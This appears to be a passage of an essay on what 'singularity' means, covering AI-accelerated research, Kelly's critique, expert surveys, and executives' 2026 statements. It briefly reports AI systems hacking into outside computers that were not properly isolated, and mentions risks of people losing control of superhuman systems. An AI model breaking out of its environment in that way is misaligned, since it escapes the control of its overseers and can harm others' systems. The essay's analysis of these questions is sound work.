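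These statements can all be true. Suppose coding takes up half of a research project, and AI makes it four times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes five-eighths of the original time, so research goes 1.6 times as fast. AI speeds up AI research in this example but does not double the rate of progress, and a one-off gain like this is not enough for a runaway. Cunningham and colleagues likewise concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though their estimate was very uncertain.

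All the Anthropic figures are self-assessments, and the company used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude leads. The finding of no doubling is perhaps the more credible one, because a company that sells AI has little commercial reason to understate how useful its models are. It does have another reason to do so, since reporting a doubling might bring stricter safety requirements.

### Which abilities have to be superhuman?

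Epoch's index ranks models by a single number but doesn't mark a point at which they become superhuman. Kevin Kelly thinks there could be no such point. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a Technium essay written before today's language models, he argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

Kelly asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale. Nobody has evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much less intelligent in other ways. Machines also have uneven abilities. A calculator is far better than anyone at arithmetic and useless at almost everything else. Kelly expects people to build many new kinds of minds that are different from ours but not superior to them.

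"Smarter than humans" can be meaningful even though Kelly is right that no natural scale ranks all minds. A machine better than the ablest people at every intellectual activity would be superhuman on any reasonable scale, however much weight the scale gave to arithmetic or conversation. Good defines the ultraintelligent machine in this way. The lack of a natural scale is a problem only when a machine is better than people at some things and worse at others.

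Kelly replies that this difficulty will never go away. He thinks minds face the same trade-offs as other machines, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. He compares intelligence with physical power. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything.

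Recent models are evidence against a strict version of this claim, because the same model can write programs, prove theorems and hold a conversation, often at a high level. But their abilities are still uneven. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The model scored 99.9% with software that included features OpenAI designed to manage its memory. So whether a model falls short of people on the same puzzles can depend on the software used to run it.

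Kelly's comparison with the industrial revolution also suggests, though he did not intend it, that a collection of AI systems with uneven abilities might transform human life. Specialised engines and looms did so, although no single machine matched the full range of a human body's abilities. Such a transformation could satisfy Kurzweil's 2001 definition of the Singularity, a rupture caused by rapid technological change, even if no machine met Good's definition.

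If AI abilities stay uneven, there may be no single moment when machines become superhuman. Machines passed people at arithmetic in the middle of the twentieth century, at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016 and 2017. They may pass people at research mathematics in one year and at running a company in another. The date when superhuman intelligence arrives therefore depends on which abilities we choose and how much weight we give them. It arrived decades ago if one superhuman ability is enough, but it may not arrive until long after machines have changed the world if every ability is required.

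This is a problem for anyone who defines the singularity as the arrival of superhuman intelligence, because the singularity then has no definite date either. It is less of a problem for anyone who defines it as runaway AI improvement, which could begin at a fairly definite time even if machines were still worse than people at unrelated work.

Kelly also found no evidence that AI's performance was growing exponentially. When he asked Kurzweil about this, Kurzweil answered that each new level of ability takes exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so the levels rise only linearly. Epoch's index has looked roughly linear since 2024. METR's measure, however, now provides evidence of exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. Whether other abilities are growing exponentially depends on the scale used to measure them.

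### Why steady progress cannot rule out a later break

Epoch's index has risen steadily, which is evidence that superhuman performance at a few difficult tasks does not immediately set off runaway progress. It is much weaker evidence that runaway progress won't follow when machines can do all of AI research, because nobody has yet observed progress under that condition.

A steady total can also hide a part that is growing quickly. Suppose that people contribute less to an index each year because good ideas are getting harder to find, while the contribution of AI doubles. The numbers here are invented:

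| Year | Points from people's work | Points from AI's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| 6 | 4 | 32 | 36 |

The total alone would show four years of perfectly steady progress and no sign of the change in the fifth. To detect the change earlier, researchers would have to measure how much AI contributes, as Anthropic has begun to do. The share of the work that Claude leads rose steeply in six months, but this doesn't measure Claude's share of the progress.

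Epoch can add a point to its index only when it has test results for a new model, and companies usually release their leading models weeks or months apart. Vinge thought a hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours, so it could begin and end between two points on the index. Tests on which models already score near the maximum would not show it clearly either, because a model that scores 97.6% has little room to improve.

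World population growth changed in the opposite direction, but it shows how long a total can hide a change in growth. The growth rate peaked in 1963, and by the 1970s it had fallen below the rate von Foerster's formula required. For about two decades after that, the population was still larger than the formula predicted, so comparing only the totals would not have revealed the slowdown.

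## Surveys of experts and the changing use of the two words

Asking researchers about superhuman intelligence and runaway progress separately gives better evidence of whether people think of them as one idea or two than an index of AI progress, which doesn't measure what people think. So does looking at which word people use when they are free to choose.

### From human-level machines to superhuman ones

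In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. He also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought this risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe this poll as a forerunner of the one they ran in 2012 and 2013.

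The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited living authors in AI. Of these, 170 (31%) replied.

The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that matches or beats an ordinary person in most professions. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of existing by 2040. The survey then asked respondents to assume that such a machine existed and to estimate the chance that some machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%, and the averages were 19% and 62%. On average, respondents therefore put 43% on the 28 years in between and 38% on later or never.

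If respondents had expected a human-level machine to set off Good's explosion almost at once, the two-year figure should have been close to 100%. But the question was about when superhuman machines would arrive, not how. If people needed 25 years of steady improvements to make human-level machines superhuman, that would count towards the 75% just as an explosion would.

The 75% also depends on who replied. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. Participants in the conferences on general intelligence gave a median of 90% for thirty years, while the most cited authors gave 50%. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer the questionnaire, calling it biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to settle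 whether refusals by people like Dreyfus had distorted the result.

Müller and Bostrom kept the word "singularity" out of the questionnaire because it would have associated their survey with particular groups or opinions. This was sensible, but it means the answers show only whether respondents thought one event would bring about another, not whether they thought two words had the same meaning.

### What follows a machine that is better at everything

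AI Impacts has run a larger survey four times. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the first in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. They also used the name "high-level machine intelligence", but defined it much more demandingly, as unaided machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

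Machines that met this definition would already be superhuman in a modest sense, though they might not surpass the best person in each field. The questions about what would happen next are therefore close to the question of whether superhuman intelligence leads to a runaway. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be *vastly* better than humans at all tasks two years later, a 20% chance of explosive technological improvement worldwide in the same period, and an 80% chance of a dramatic increase in technological progress within thirty years.

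Grace and colleagues also asked whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Half of the respondents thought this unlikely or quite unlikely, 29% thought it likely or quite likely, and 21% thought the chances about even.

The typical respondent thought that explosive progress would probably not occur within two years of machines becoming better than human workers at everything. Anyone who took "explosion" to mean only the arrival of such machines would have answered 100%.

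Respondents as a group also rated explosive technological progress more likely than vastly superhuman AI. Anyone who thought that such progress required vastly superhuman AI should have rated it no more likely than the AI. Each person answered a random selection of the questions, so chance may explain part of the gap. But some researchers apparently thought that machines only somewhat better than people could transform technology, perhaps because companies could run so many of them.

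These researchers were not always good forecasters. They expected machines to take about 43 years to routinely prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, which looks much too long after OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 2026. Their poor forecasts do not matter much here, because a person can be wrong about when two events will happen and still regard them as different events.

### Different answers to nearly the same question

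A more serious problem with inferring different ideas from different answers is that experts can answer nearly equivalent questions very differently. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when all *occupations* would be fully automatable, and others when machines would be better at all *tasks*. If a machine can do every task better and more cheaply than a human worker, it can do every job, so the dates should be close, but they were 77 years apart.

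The gap has persisted. AI Impacts carried out the fourth wave in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives those results, along with the earlier dates for all tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the third wave and compares it with the second.

| Wave | Respondents | 50% chance that machines are better at all tasks | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
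|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

According to Portfolio, the researchers do not know why the gap is so large, although differences in the definitions and in how they asked the questions may explain part of it.

A similar inconsistency in 2016 affects how to read the answers about a runaway. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to be better at all tasks within 30 years, but expected automating the job of AI researcher to take 109 years. For North Americans, the figures were 74 and about 124 years. A runaway requires machines to do AI research, so someone thinking of the later date would naturally doubt that an explosion would follow within two years. The low figures for an explosion may therefore have arisen partly because respondents did not take the definition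 literally.

The form of the question also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. Those asked for a year expected machines that are better than humans at all tasks about 30% sooner, although the difference was only just statistically significant.

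The questions about an explosion are still better evidence than a comparison of dates. Different people answered the questions about tasks and occupations, so nobody had to reconcile the two. For the explosion questions, respondents had to suppose that high-level machine intelligence already existed and then judge whether an explosion would follow within two years. Different wording might change the 10% and the 20% considerably, but would be unlikely to bring both close to 100%.

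The response rate has fallen each time AI Impacts widened its sample. It was 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, when AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had not opened the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

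Either bias could change how likely an explosion appears to be, but neither is a reason to think that the people who didn't reply treat superhuman machines and an explosion as the same thing.

A small poll from October 2026 asked about the present instead of the future. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 5.9% thought superintelligence already existed, while 26.2% thought recursive self-improvement did. Cybernews had described the latter as AI that speeds up its own research and development by helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human help. At least one in five of the researchers therefore thought that machines had begun to improve themselves before any of them was superintelligent. Yudkowsky had imagined events in that order in 1998.

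### Why people stopped saying "singularity"

As researchers began to ask about these claims separately, many of them stopped using the word "singularity", which had combined the claims. One reason was that it had come to sound religious. Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) called the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", after the belief of some Christians that God will suddenly take the faithful up to heaven. The comparison offers a reason why people might want to believe in a singularity, but it does not show that the belief is false.

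The comparison also fits some senses of the word much better than others. It suits Kurzweil's dated prediction that people would transcend their biology, which resembles a prophecy, but not a forecast that machines will do better research than people by 2040, even if that forecast is wrong. People who cared mainly about superhuman machines therefore had a good reason to choose another word.

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It had just sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, an organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, and had agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two. The new name is therefore limited evidence of a change in how people used the word "singularity". Still, it was a natural choice, because the institute had defined the singularity as the creation of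 smarter-than-human intelligence and could describe its subject without the word.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom preferred more precise terms to "singularity". He wrote that people had used the word "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had acquired almost millenarian "techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings were irrelevant to his argument. He had complained about the same ambiguity in 1998, but then he had only asked people to say which sense they meant.

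He used "superintelligence" for any intellect that is much better than people at thinking in almost every field that matters, a definition that Müller and Bostrom repeat. He called the runaway an "intelligence explosion" and discussed separately how fast the change might be. These terms let him say that superintelligence might arrive without an explosion, which would be confusing if one word covered both.

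But Bostrom's new vocabulary had no name for Vinge's most lasting added claim, that people would find it harder to understand what came after superhuman intelligence. This claim received less attention than the others. Müller and Bostrom did not ask about it. The closest question in the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues was when a machine would be able to explain its moves in any computer game it played well, in a way that a layman would find concise and complete. The median answer was about ten years.

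### A singularity that nobody notices

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the word back to wide attention with *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In the next sentence he wrote that humanity was *close* to building digital superintelligence, and that so far this was "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

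Altman believed that the takeoff had begun before superintelligence existed, but Kurzweil expects superhuman machines first and the Singularity some years later. Neither of them uses "the singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

It is less clear what Altman's singularity adds. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. But Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, notes that Altman described only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said this was different from an AI system rewriting its own code without human help. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* finds several feedback loops in Altman's essay, in which AI speeds up research and leads to better AI and robots, which build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI. It takes "gentle" to mean the effects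 will be big but manageable, even mundane.

On this reading, Altman's account still included feedback but no longer a sudden break. He also gave no sign that people were finding the world harder to understand. Vinge allowed for a gradual transition in 1998 but still expected progress to become "qualitatively less understandable".

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, as Kurzweil pointed out, so if any feedback of this kind is enough, the singularity began long before there was any real AI. A gentle singularity differs from ordinary progress only if the feedback becomes strong enough to sustain itself, or if people stop directing it.

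The image of the event horizon suggests a further claim, that there is no way back. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Bostrom's comparison with someone who glides over a black hole's horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, though everything seems the same as before. This would explain how Altman could find the world so normal after the takeoff had started. It also makes his statement very hard to test, because life would seem just as normal if we had not crossed any horizon. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive whom The Week also quotes, accepted that a gentler singularity might be under way, but he saw no evidence of a runaway beyond human control. He also denied that rapid progress meant people had passed a point of no return.

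Altman's word "gentle" is a prediction about the outcome, not part of the concept of the singularity. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* criticises this prediction, arguing that his essay tries to reassure people when the default outcome is not fine at all. Someone could therefore agree with Altman that the singularity has begun but expect it to end in disaster.

### Four executives in 2026

Several other executives used the word in 2026, and Shivam argues that they used it to express different positions. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity" and described current progress in AI agents as a dress rehearsal. A rehearsal comes before the event, so he seems to have meant that the singularity was near but had not arrived. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* nevertheless lists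 him among those who think its early stages have begun.

On 22 July Elon Musk wrote, "We are in the Singularity". According to Live Science, he pointed to AI systems that had hacked into outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. These feats show ability but don't show that AI is improving itself, so Musk came closer than the others to using the word just for very capable machines. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, doubted that the hacking was even a turning point in technology, and blamed it on people who had failed to isolate the systems properly.

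Three days later Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* notes his earlier prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence in most fields by 2030. If he still held that view, he thought the singularity had begun up to four years before AI would reach that level.

In March, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence had effectively already arrived, but he later dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up". The two views are consistent because a machine that matches people at every kind of task need not set off runaway progress. The scientist Gary Marcus complained that the executives who claimed the singularity had arrived had not defined the term, so it is unclear how much they and Huang disagreed.

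Journalists who covered these claims had to define the word for their readers. The Week calls the singularity the point at which humankind can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. Live Science defines it as the point after which people can no longer predict or control how technology evolves. Mint's definition combines machines overtaking human intelligence with improvement that is hard to predict or control. All three definitions include more than superhuman intelligence, though three articles are too few to show how often people use each sense.

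### "Super Intelligence" in official documents

Governments took up the word "superintelligence". The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed the voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September. The accord deals with internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. Officials had good reason to prefer a word for the technology, because auditors can inspect a system that a company is building but not a break in history, and because the word did not commit officials to a runaway or a date.

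Even this choice was partly political. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it an AI dialogue in its statement.

Researchers who were worried about a runaway used Good's term that month. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes an explosion in which "years of advances are compressed into months or less". The dangers it lists include AI advancing faster than society can keep up with and people losing control of superhuman systems. The first danger comes from the speed of progress, so a government might try to prevent it by slowing automated research. The second comes from what the machines can do, and could arise even if they had taken decades to build.

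"Intelligence explosion" is more specific than "singularity", but its meaning has also become less precise. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as AI developing better AI "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth. But if each step were larger and quicker than the one before, growth would be faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues also use the term much more strictly than Davidson and colleagues. Two researchers could therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to expect an intelligence explosion, just as Bostrom's colleagues could about the singularity in 1998.
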